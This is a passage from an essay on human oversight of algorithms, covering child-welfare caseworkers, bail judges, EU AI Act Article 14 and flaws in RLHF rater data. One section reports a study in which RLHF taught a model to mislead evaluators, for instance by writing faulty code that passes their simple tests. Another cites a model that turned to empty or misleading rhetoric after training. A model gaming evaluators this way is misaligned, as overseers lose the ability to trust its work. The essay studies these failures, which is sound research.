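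They were less successful with scores that were too high. Except among the very highest scores, they treated overestimated cases much like correctly scored ones. They rejected only 43% of the flags that should not have appeared, compared with 34% of all flags.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a follow-up by the same researchers, controlled for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. A wrong flag roughly doubled the odds of an investigation, beyond the effect of an overestimated score. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect, but it fits the paper's conclusion that workers showed slight automation bias where they needed approval to disagree with the algorithm. The workers' decisions also led to much smaller racial and economic disparities than the algorithm alone would have, but the disparities were no smaller than before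 the county introduced it.

These results don't prove that the workers noticed the errors, because a worker who hears an alarming call and gives the score little weight will send the case for investigation whether the score is right or wrong. That protects children when the score is wrong but loses some of the benefit of an accurate score.

The study raises a problem for Green's proposal to test oversight in a laboratory first. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that workers may respond differently to an imaginary call than to a real allegation of child abuse. Researchers could not ethically feed false scores to a real hotline, so an accidental fault may provide the best evidence available.

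### Caseworkers who changed the inputs

An official who disagrees with an algorithm can also change the information that goes into it. Saxena and Guha (2023) describe this in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, based on a child-welfare agency in Wisconsin that they studied for two years, including by observing 80 meetings and interviewing 20 staff.

The state required the agency to assess foster children with CANS, a list of 104 items about their needs and strengths. Its designers meant it to help the people involved in a case communicate with each other. An algorithm now uses the answers to recommend mental health services, choose one of five levels of foster care and calculate what the foster parents will be paid.

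CANS covers only the previous 30 days. One child had a severe mental health crisis every year around the holidays, and a foster parent had to leave work to provide full-time care. Staff knew the crisis was coming but had nowhere to record it, so they raised the child's scores in advance. They also exaggerated children's needs to get foster parents enough money to keep a placement going, or changed scores because the recommended type of home had no vacancies. Some foster parents pressured staff by demanding the rate they had received for a previous child. Foster parents could lose income by doing their job well, because the payment fell as a child's behavior improved.

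New caseworkers learned from experienced colleagues how to adjust the answers without attracting attention. Their methods resemble those of the Veterans Administration doctors who used the pre-admission exception to treat outpatients. The adjustments helped keep children in stable homes, but they also sent some children to services they did not need and made the data a poor record of children's needs. Because staff appeared on paper to follow the algorithm, a supervisor who counted only overrides would have missed all this.

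Saxena and Guha found that staff were much happier with another tool, 7ei. They use it to score seven aspects of a child's situation, such as relationships and the support available to caregivers, and to track how the scores change, rather than to predict a single outcome. The agency gave staff extensive training and held meetings where experienced colleagues helped with difficult cases. It taught only one person in each team to do the scoring, so the others could concentrate on the discussion.

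Staff said 7ei improved their decisions, though legal obstacles still blocked some of their plans. Their accounts are weaker evidence than a measured improvement in children's lives. Most of those interviewed were supervisors or specialists, not the caseworkers who visit families. The training and meetings might have helped even without the tool.

### Why the findings differ

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. The bail study compared judges' decisions with those of a working algorithm, while the hotline study looked at what workers did when the algorithm malfunctioned. The same person could reject many faulty scores and still make worse decisions than a working algorithm.

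A small calculation shows why an algorithm's error rate matters so much. Suppose it is wrong in 10 of every 100 cases. An official who rejects half of the wrong recommendations corrects five errors. But if the same official also rejects just 5% of the 90 correct recommendations, that adds 4.5 new errors and cancels almost all of the benefit. If e is the algorithm's error rate, overrides reduce errors only when:

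share of wrong recommendations rejected / share of right recommendations rejected > (1 − e) / e

To correct more errors than they introduce, officials checking an algorithm that is wrong 10% of the time must be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. If the algorithm is wrong 30% of the time, they must be only about 2.3 times as likely. Officials will therefore look more useful when an algorithm is poor, and they need to become more selective as it improves.

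Officials can be that selective only if they have information the algorithm lacks. The hotline workers heard the call and could look up the family's real history, including the facts that the faulty searches had returned as zeros. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so it is unclear whether newer staff would do as well. The bail judges usually decided from a short report that contained all the algorithm's inputs and a few extra details. Those details helped the best judges but misled many of the others. The Wisconsin staff had plenty of useful information but could use it only by entering false scores.

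Incomplete feedback may explain why the weaker judges did not improve. Judges may learn in court that someone they released was dangerous, but they never learn that someone they detained was harmless, because that person has no chance to show it. This will tend to make judges too cautious. Escalation staff who ban users face the same problem, since a banned user can't show that the ban was unnecessary. Discussion with colleagues, which helped the food inspectors in King County, could supply some of the missing feedback.

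Time probably matters too. Bail hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and judges had usually made up their minds beforehand. De-Arteaga and colleagues think having time to inspect the original records helped the hotline workers, and they cite earlier research linking time pressure to overreliance on automated advice. But none of these studies varied the time allowed. Time pressure also doesn't easily explain why some bail judges did better than others under the same procedures.

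Officials also consider who will be blamed for a mistake. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. This fits the idea that judges are blamed less for a released defendant's crime when they can point to the algorithm's recommendation.

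Public attention can also make judges follow an algorithm more often without making their decisions more accurate. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain defendants. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and the rate of misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

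Albright found that the algorithm protects judges from blame, whereas in Green, Detroit's officers took the blame for it. The difference may come from how much power the worker has. A judge who followed an official recommendation can defend the decision publicly, but a detective cannot easily blame a system that the police chief is defending. A reviewer on a short contract is probably in a position closer to the detective's.

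### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU has made human oversight a legal duty for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These include many systems used in policing, asylum decisions and public benefits. Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

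- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, the EU AI Act requires at least two people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. Article 26 requires organizations that use a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

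These duties answer some of Green's criticisms. They fall on the companies and agencies, so an agency can't claim to have met them by appointing an untrained official with no real power to disagree. The law also names automation bias as a danger, but awareness of a bias may not reduce it much, and the bail judges already had full authority to override the algorithm. Article 14 requires a system that people can oversee, but it doesn't include Green's requirement that agencies show the overseers' decisions are better than the algorithm's.

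The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them (*The National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. Moderating chatbot conversations is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so even then Article 14 will not cover most of the reviewers who check automated flags for AI companies.

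## Measurements of raters' judgement in AI training data

Researchers can check a bail judge's decision against what the defendant did next. A rater's choice between two chatbot answers has no such outcome, so researchers compare it with a list of principles or with what the same rater said on another occasion. With each method, they have found a lot of discretion in AI training data, but they have learned much less about why raters used it as they did.

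### How a shortcut gets into the reward

The earlier formula that predicts raters' choices from the gap between two scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. In shorter notation, with r for an answer's score, it is:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The function σ, called the logistic function, converts any number into a probability. Turning the formula around gives the difference in reward that a split among raters implies:

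r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

If 60% of raters prefer answer A, its lead is ln(0.60 / 0.40), or 0.41. If 75% prefer it, the lead is ln(0.75 / 0.25), or 1.10.

Suppose 60% of careful raters would choose answer A over answer B, but half the ratings come from hurried raters, who pick the longer answer 90% of the time. If A is longer, its overall share is 75%, and its lead in log-odds rises from 0.41 among careful raters to 1.10. If A is shorter, its share falls to 35% and its lead to −0.62, so the reward model favors B even though most of the careful raters would choose A.

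Collecting more ratings under the same conditions does not correct this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), which proposes a hypothesis and contains no rater data, gives the arithmetic. If a fraction f of ratings come from people in an altered state, such as exhaustion, and that state changes their chance of choosing A by δ, the overall share choosing A moves by f × δ. In the example above, the shift is 0.5 × 30 = 15 points, whether there are a hundred ratings or a million.

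Even a shift from 50% to 53% adds 0.12 to the reward gap. With the weak fine-tuning penalty of 0.1 from the earlier example, a chatbot that had written the two answers equally often would then write the favored one about 77% of the time.

Raters who share an office, a manager and a time limit also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. For groups of equal size:

effective number of raters = N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

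Here N is the total number of raters, n is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between answers within a group. A thousand raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of only 0.1, count as about 48 independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these values for illustration and note that nobody has directly measured the correlation among people who rate chatbots.

Random mistakes do less harm than shortcuts that raters share. If one in six choices is recorded backwards, a 75% preference appears as 67%, and its log-odds fall from 1.10 to 0.69. The same answer is still preferred, and the preference would disappear only if half the choices were recorded backwards.

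In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested this on real reward models by randomly switching labels in a public Anthropic preference dataset. The reward gap halved for a small model when about 16% of labels were wrong, and for a larger one when about 33% were. Developers could easily miss the damage because they usually check accuracy, meaning how often the model scores the preferred answer higher. With 10% of labels wrong, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

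Wu's results also make it harder to infer how raters judged answers from how a model behaves. As the labels got noisier, the reward models relied more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.39 with half the labels switched, when the labels contained nothing left to learn. A chatbot that writes too much may therefore have learned from raters in a hurry, or from data in which the raters' real preferences were hard to detect.

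### When written principles leave the choice to the rater

To measure alignment discretion in both algorithms and people, Buyl and colleagues took 21 short principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project on drawing up a chatbot's rules with input from users. The principles include being helpful, avoiding racism and sexism, and protecting free speech. The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, consider one principle at a time and pick which of two answers followed it better, or neither.

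The principles agree about a pair of answers if at least one principle favors one answer and none favors the other. They conflict if two principles favor different answers, and are indifferent if none favors either.

In one conversation, a user with no work experience wants to invent some for a résumé and get a job as a lawyer. One answer offers to help fix the résumé, and GPT-4o judged this answer more helpful. The other asks whether the résumé is bad because the user hasn't done what it claims, and GPT-4o judged this one better for the common good. The human rater and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the second answer, while the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 chose the first.

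Buyl and colleagues applied this method to two datasets that developers use to make chatbots safer. One was the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Wu used, with 2,354 comparisons in its test set. The other was PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University, with 16,422. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of comparisons. In the rest, either they agreed or none of them favoured either response. Each of the 21 principles favoured neither response in more than half of the comparisons, so a longer list of rules may still leave much to the rater's judgement.

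In the formulas, each preference is +1 for one answer, −1 for the other and 0 for neither. R is the rater's preference, and C and D are the preferences that two principles imply. The product of two preferences is 1 if they favour the same answer and −1 if they favour different answers.

discretion arbitrariness = P(R × C = −1 for some principle C | the principles agree, R ≠ 0)

principle supremacy of C over D = P(R × C = 1 | C × D = −1, R ≠ 0)

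Arbitrariness is how often a rater goes against principles that agree. Supremacy is how often a rater sides with one principle when it conflicts with another. The researchers also fitted a priority weight, w, for each principle so that σ(w_C − w_D) came as close as possible to the supremacy of C over D. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with principles in place of answers. If raters side with one principle in 75% of its conflicts with another, its weight should be about 1.10 higher than the other's.

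Finally, they ranked the principles by weight for each human or algorithmic annotator and compared the rankings:

discretion discrepancy = (1 − τ) / 2

Here τ is Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. If there are no ties, the discrepancy is the share of pairs of principles that two annotators rank in opposite orders.

| Annotator | Arbitrariness, Anthropic data | Arbitrariness, Peking data | Discrepancy from human raters, Anthropic data | Discrepancy from human raters, Peking data |
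|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 28.9% | 14.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3 reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral reward model | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3, before fine-tuning | 66.1% | 48.2% | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3, after fine-tuning | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral, before fine-tuning | 8.0% | 58.7% | 39.1% | 42.3% |
| Mistral, after fine-tuning | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
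| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

Choosing by coin toss would give an arbitrariness score of 50%, so the human score of 28.9% is high. It could arise if 58% of the choices were random and the rest followed the principles, or if every choice were deliberate but the raters often cared about something the principles did not cover.

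The second reading deserves some weight, because Buyl and colleagues chose the principles after the rating was finished. The Anthropic raters worked from their own ideas of harmlessness. Raters for the Peking dataset, who had specific categories of harm to look for, went against the principles half as often as the Anthropic raters when the principles agreed with each other. More specific guidelines may have helped, but the two datasets differ in other ways.

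When principles conflicted, the Anthropic raters most strongly favored rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, though no principle prevailed in every conflict. They gave low priority to helpfulness, obedience and protecting free speech. This ranking is consistent with the data being about avoiding harm.

The reward models the researchers trained on these choices reproduced the human priorities fairly well. When principles agreed, the models also went against them less often than the Anthropic raters did, perhaps because a model fitted to thousands of choices picks up their common patterns and loses some one-off mistakes.

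Fine-tuning Llama-3 and Mistral with those reward models did not bring their rankings of the principles closer to the human raters'. Buyl and colleagues conclude that this kind of training may not pass human discretion on to a chatbot. However, they measured a chatbot's priorities by having it choose between two finished answers, while fine-tuning changes what it writes. A model could therefore write much more cautiously after fine-tuning and still judge finished answers poorly. Both models were also small, and none of the systems in the table is current.

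GPT-4o's near-perfect score means little, since GPT-4o had also decided what the principles implied. The same problem affects the human figures to some extent, because a rater who reads "reject cruelty" differently from GPT-4o will look arbitrary. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that applying even a single principle can require discretion.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

A rater's choices can be compared with each other without an outside judge. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that companies should find out whether a rating expresses a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with others. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers to the same political question months apart.

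Ghafouri and colleagues divide ratings into four kinds. A non-attitude is a rating from someone who has no opinion. A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the process, such as a misread answer. The remaining ratings are genuine preferences, which may still be weak.

To tell these apart, a company can show a rater the same item again later, reword it, reverse the order of the two answers, or ask several questions about the same value. The basic measure is simple:

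consistency = number of repeated items with matching ratings / number of repeated items

Ratings within 15 points of each other on a scale from 0 to 100 count as matching. A rating that changes over time suggests a non-attitude, while one that changes with the wording of the question suggests a constructed preference. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will pass all these tests, so researchers need interviews or comparisons between groups to find out how raters understand the question.

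In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, the researchers found 44 cases where the same person rated an identical exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, including one person's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello". They classified another 14 as constructed preferences, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That answer could seem balanced or evasive. These labels are the researchers' interpretations. The researchers labelled only cases chosen for being inconsistent, so the counts don't measure how common non-attitudes are overall.

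The paper reports an overall inconsistency rate in PRISM of 20% of similar pairs in its main count and 55% in a check with a far larger pool, which makes both figures hard to rely on. PluriHarms offers a cleaner test. In it, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, and three pairs of requests asked for much the same thing in different words. A rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it. The average ratings for those two versions differed by 15 points.

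To see how this affects a company's labels, Ghafouri and colleagues gave each rater an inconsistency ratio for each theme, such as privacy or self-harm:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within a theme / average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores for a theme vary as much as scores picked at random. For 18.6% of requests, removing raters with high ratios changed the majority's verdict on whether the request was harmful.

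The paper's appendix describes a simulation with five raters at a time. It reports that 17 requests changed label when only the more consistent half of raters took part, and 11 when only the less consistent half did, but it doesn't show how the 18.6% figure follows from these counts. Removing any raters will sometimes change the result of a close vote. The effect of inconsistency is therefore only the change beyond what removing the same number of raters at random would cause, which is probably smaller than 18.6%.

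The more consistent half also rated requests as 13.19 points more harmful on average. The paper's abstract mistakenly presents this gap between the two halves as the shift from filtering out inconsistent raters. If the halves are the same size, removing the less consistent one raises the overall average by only about 6.6 points, which is still a sizeable change for a step that looks like routine quality control.

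The ratio may also make careful raters look inconsistent. Suppose a theme contains three dangerous requests and two harmless ones that mention the same subject. A strict rater who scores all five at 90 has no variance within the theme. A rater who gives 90 to the dangerous ones and 20 to the others has a variance of 1,176, despite having read more closely. This might explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. The repeated "Hello" ratings can't show whether it does, because they come from a different dataset.

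Whatever the cause, companies can't easily screen for it, because age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in raters' ratios. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent ratings or giving them less weight would produce a better reward model.

Wu found another sign that raters can be weakly committed to their choices. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot answers and explained each choice on the next page. Four times per person, that page secretly presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants missed 91% of these switches. One had picked an answer connecting Lucifer with the planet Venus, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

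This casts doubt on the raters' explanations. A company that asks raters to justify their choices may get plausible reasons that had nothing to do with those choices. The original choices may still have been careful, since people can choose sensibly and then forget what they chose.

### Experiments on time, pay and instructions

The datasets above record what raters chose under whatever conditions they happened to work under. Experiments have so far only partly shown how those conditions affect raters' choices.

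*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment with a time limit. Participants had three minutes to judge a model's answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. The 35 readers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the ten programmers were experienced college students. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. They judged outputs from the same model before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

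Fine-tuning made the model more convincing but hardly more accurate. The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models, one built from judgements of similar answers and the other from general chatbot preferences.

| Task | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from similar judgements | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
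| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the programming experiment, a shortcut that evaluators took shaped the model's behavior. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem. The model learned to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests, including tests it had never seen. These programs were also harder to read, which made evaluators rely even more on testing.

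The experiment did not measure the effect of the time limit, because everyone who did the same task had the same limit. The first row of the table is evidence against time pressure as the whole explanation. Its reward model was trained on judgements from people who had no time limit, and the fine-tuned model still became much better at misleading evaluators. More time might still have helped the evaluators catch the misleading output.

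Later work suggests that raters would make some errors however long they had to read. *RLHS* (2025) points out that the value of advice often depends on what happens after the user follows it. In simulated consultations, people's immediate feedback frequently misrepresented how useful the advice turned out to be, and training on it made the model worse for users. The paper proposes showing people a simulated outcome before collecting their feedback. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar gap between satisfaction and honesty. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers got the top satisfaction rating, but in a marketplace-based test the model used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

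There is less evidence about pay. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of how researchers measure agreement between annotators, reports that a flat fee per item gives slow, careful workers very low hourly wages and rewards speed over accuracy. It recommends hourly rates based on how long the work really takes. This fits the earlier comparison with piecework, but the review summarizes other people's findings and doesn't measure how much a change in pay would affect raters' preferences.

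*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) examines what a bonus should depend on. In the study, 90 people rated chatbot answers for a base payment, plus a bonus if they got every gold question right. Those who did better on the gold questions also tended to do better on the rest. This supports using gold questions to find careful raters, but it doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful.

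In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that comparing raters with experts works poorly for preferences, because good raters can legitimately differ. They propose checking whether raters make the same choice when they see the same comparison again, and basing pay on that consistency. This respects differences of opinion, but a rater who always picks the longer answer would also earn the bonus, because their choices would be perfectly consistent.

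At least one experiment has directly tested the effect of instructions. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a study in which people chose between pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car, one showing faster driving that would be dangerous if the car made a mistake and the other showing slower, safer driving. The researchers first influenced what participants believed about the car's abilities, and this significantly changed their choices. Similarly, a rater who thinks a chatbot is usually reliable may judge a risky answer differently from one who does not, even if both follow the same guideline.

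Guidelines can also narrow what raters produce. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite a finding by Parmar and colleagues that annotators may copy patterns in a dataset creator's instructions, which can make a model trained on the data seem better than it is. This problem differs from the one Lipsky describes. Clearer instructions with more examples might raise agreement among raters only because the raters are imitating the examples.

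None of this evidence separates the effect of time from that of pay, which the comparison of patent examiners' promotions with their ordinary pay rises partly did. A company could separate them quite cheaply by randomly giving some raters twice as much time, and paying some in each group by the hour and others by the item. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 53% in how often raters choose the longer answer, it would need about 4,400 independent ratings per group. It would need more if raters in the same team influence each other, but large projects collect far more ratings than that.

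### Whether disagreement is a fault

Many researchers would object that disagreement among raters often reflects real differences in values, which a company should want to know about. Wu cites work finding that raters' preferences diverge in more than 30% of examples, for systematic rather than random reasons. Two people may disagree about the thriller scene because one gives more weight to artistic freedom and the other to the safety of stalking victims.

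Ghafouri and colleagues accept this but reply that it applies only when the raters hold the values in question. If two raters each score the scene twice, one might give it 80 both times and the other 20 both times, or each might give it 80 once and 20 once. Both patterns produce the same four scores, but the first is a stable disagreement that a company might want to represent, while in the second neither rater has a settled view. Researchers can distinguish the two only if the dataset identifies raters and repeats items, and the most widely used datasets rarely repeat items.

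This reply works better for the greeting that one person scored 10, 50 and 100 than for a hard question on which a thoughtful person might feel torn. Someone who chooses answer A three times out of four has a weak preference for A, and a reward lead of 1.10 represents it quite fairly. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such a preference can be defensible, provided the variation comes from weighing real considerations rather than from the order of the answers on the screen.

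Filtering for consistency can also favour some values over others. In PluriHarms the less consistent raters were more permissive, so a company that removed them would get a stricter chatbot without anyone deciding to make it stricter. That could be an improvement if the permissive scores came from inattention, but if they came from people who saw more context in each request, the company would have dropped a legitimate view. Under the first of Coyne's roles, in which raters apply the designers' judgement, the company can settle this by checking which group agrees with its policy staff. That check doesn't settle the question if raters are there to represent the public.

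The same caution applies to the word "arbitrary" in Buyl and colleagues. Going against 21 principles that agree is a fault only if those principles cover everything that matters. Raters who repeatedly go against them in similar cases may have noticed a gap in the guidelines, like the caseworkers in St. Louis who gave the better housing program to people who would gain more from it.

### Information missing from preference data

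A typical preference dataset contains the user's request, the two answers and the rater's choice. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, it often includes a timestamp for each rating but not always a reliable way to identify the rater. It usually leaves out workload, time spent on the task, breaks and what the rater had read beforehand. A rater who rushed, one who disagreed with the policy and one who tried to guess what the client wanted can therefore leave identical records.

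This makes it impossible to say how much of the 28.9% in the Anthropic data is coping in Lipsky's sense, or to estimate how many careless ratings came from impossible time limits and how many from people who could have taken longer.

Companies with fuller records could learn more. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for changes in raters' choices during a session, and for sudden changes across many raters when a guideline or model version changes. If choices stay stable after allowing for the topic, model and guidelines, working conditions probably matter less than Lipsky's theory predicts. If raters increasingly choose the longer answer toward the end of a shift, tiredness is a plausible cause, but the raters may also have learned which answers pass the checks. Distinguishing these explanations would require raters' own accounts, or an experiment that changed the length of the shift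 but not the checks.

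## What raters and leaked documents report

Preference datasets rarely record how long a rater had for each task or which version of the guidelines applied. Raters know both, and some have described their work to reporters, unions and researchers. Reporters have also obtained a few internal documents, mostly from projects for Google and OpenAI. These sources describe raters' working conditions and some of the routines they use to cope. Nobody has published a comparison of those conditions with the ratings produced under them.

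### Minutes per task

A rater at GlobalLogic, the outsourcing firm that rates chatbot answers for Google, told *The Guardian* in September 2025 that the timer for each task had shrunk from 30 minutes to 15. Another said the instruction was to "just get the numbers done". Only the rater's account supports the cut to 15 minutes, but the 30-minute figure has some independent support. According to The Decoder's *Google pits its Gemini AI against Anthropic's Claude in internal benchmarking tests*, internal documents seen by TechCrunch show that Google's contractors had up to 30 minutes to compare answers from the two models.

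Contractors who reviewed answers from Bard, Google's chatbot before Gemini, also complained about the pace, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. Some earned as little as $14 an hour.

Other projects allow much less time. One fact-checker at Digitive, a staffing firm that supplies GlobalLogic, had five minutes per task. A 2026 study by Aapti Institute, an Indian research group, and GIZ, the German government's development agency, drew on more than 35 expert interviews and three group discussions. One expert described a limit of 50 seconds. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) describes a former manager who had to enforce a quota of 50 tasks a day, which leaves 9.6 minutes per task in an eight-hour day.

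These limits are hard to compare because fifty seconds may be plenty for labeling a photograph, while 30 minutes may be too little for checking a long legal answer. A more useful measure is whether raters have enough time for their tasks. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. About 110 of those surveyed had to meet an "average estimated time" for their tasks, and more than half of this group felt it was often too short to do the task accurately.

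Some workers also go unpaid for time beyond the estimate. A rater at Telus, another of Google's vendors, had to check whether YouTube videos broke the rules, and said the company paid for only five minutes even if the video lasted three hours. At $14 an hour, five minutes earns $1.17, so a rater who watched a three-hour video in full would make about 39 cents an hour.

A former worker for the platform Outlier said some tasks expired after an hour and then paid nothing. On another project, testers had two hours to make a model misbehave and were paid only if it did. This gave testers near the deadline a reason to count a doubtful answer as misbehavior, though the worker did not admit to doing so.

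Payment rules like these turn an hourly wage into nearly a piece rate, so the timer sets both the time allowed for a task and the pay for it.

The American survey also found that many workers had idle time, unlike the staff in Lipsky's overloaded offices. Two-thirds of the respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks to appear, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said their employers paid them for time when no tasks were available. Many of these workers still have to rush the tasks they get, but the survey did not separate projects, so the rushed and idle hours may belong to different ones. Where they belong to the same project, the client could allow more time per task without recruiting anyone, as long as it paid for the extra minutes.

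Competition between vendors may be part of the reason raters hurry. A Digitive worker recalled a meeting at which the person in charge of Google's rating projects told raters to get their times down or lose their jobs, because "we don't have this project yet". By the worker's account, the raters were hurrying to help win a contract.

### Guidelines that change during the work

Raters also struggle to find out what their employers want. In the American survey, only 14% thought the standards for remaining in good standing were completely clear. Pidoux and colleagues received 81 responses, almost all from current or former content moderators in Africa. Of the 63 people who answered a question about problems at work, 40 chose unclear expectations. Neither result separates confusion about the guidelines for judging content from confusion about the targets for judging workers.

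Some of the confusion comes from constant revision. GlobalLogic raters complained to *The Guardian* about fast-changing guidelines. Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army* quotes one who had "no idea where it was going, how it was being used". A fact-checker in Florida told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that instructions often went through three or four revisions in a row, and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of poor or unusable work, which would make the people who write the instructions responsible for most of it.

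*The Guardian* reported that one revision to the guidelines allowed a model to repeat hateful material that the user had supplied, but not to introduce any itself. Google replied that its policy on hate speech had not changed.

Both could be true, because a company can leave a policy alone while changing the instructions for applying it. The new guideline also has a reasonable purpose, since someone who pastes in an abusive message and asks for help reporting it may need the chatbot to quote it. But a researcher who compared the new ratings with Google's public policy might conclude that the raters had become lax, when they were following the latest guideline and any drift would have started with the people who wrote it.

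Frequent changes can also leave a dataset with a standard nobody chose. Imagine that 90% of raters would mark an answer that repeats a user's slur as a violation under the old guideline, and 10% would under the new one. If a quarter of the raters are still using the old guideline, 30% of all ratings will mark it as a violation:

0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%

The reward model would then learn a mild disapproval that matches neither version. Engineers could avoid this by recording which version each rater had read, but that is harder when revisions arrive faster than raters read them.

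### The end of the option to skip

Google's old instruction, quoted by Android Authority, told Gemini raters to skip tasks for which they lacked "critical expertise", for example in coding or math. In December 2024, TechCrunch saw new guidance that no longer let them skip these tasks. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* also reported the change. Raters were now supposed to judge the parts they understood and, according to TechCrunch, note that they lacked the relevant knowledge.

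The change is easier to establish than most of what raters describe, because a reporter saw the wording, but its effects are less certain. One GlobalLogic worker who had to handle material on chemotherapy for bladder cancer told *The Guardian* about imagining a newly diagnosed person sitting in a car and searching for it. Another rater, at a different staffing firm, recognized that a model had given false advice when it recommended ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder, but someone else might have missed the error.

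Suppose 30% of the raters who receive a specialized question have the expertise to judge it, and these raters prefer the correct answer 90% of the time. The rest can judge only how convincing the answers sound, and prefer the correct one 55% of the time. Overall, raters would then prefer the correct answer about 66% of the time.

| Rule | Ratings collected from 100 raters | Share preferring the correct answer | Correct answer's lead in the reward model |
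|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts skip | 30 | 90% | 2.20 |
| Everyone rates | 100 | 65.5% | 0.64 |

The company gets more than three times as many ratings but a much weaker signal. If the wrong answer is more fluent and only 30% of non-experts choose the correct one, the overall share choosing correctly falls to 48%, and the reward model learns to score the wrong answer higher. The notes could prevent this only if someone uses them to give those ratings less weight.

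Google could fairly reply that a rater with no medical training can still judge whether an answer is clear, polite and responsive to the question. But a single overall preference mixes these judgements with ones that need medical training. Splitting the rating into parts, as Coyne recommends for harmfulness, would let the company keep only the judgements the rater is qualified to make.

Raters don't skip tasks only because they lack expertise. In the American survey, more than 60% skipped or escalated tasks at least once in a while because the allotted time was too short, and 33% did so often every week. Lipsky described this preference for easy cases, which can leave the hardest questions to the raters who are slowest to pass them on. A ban on skipping stops this, but raters still have the same few minutes and can comply by guessing quickly. Aapti Institute and GIZ heard of a similar ban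 in content moderation, where workers could not skip any "tickets" in their queue.

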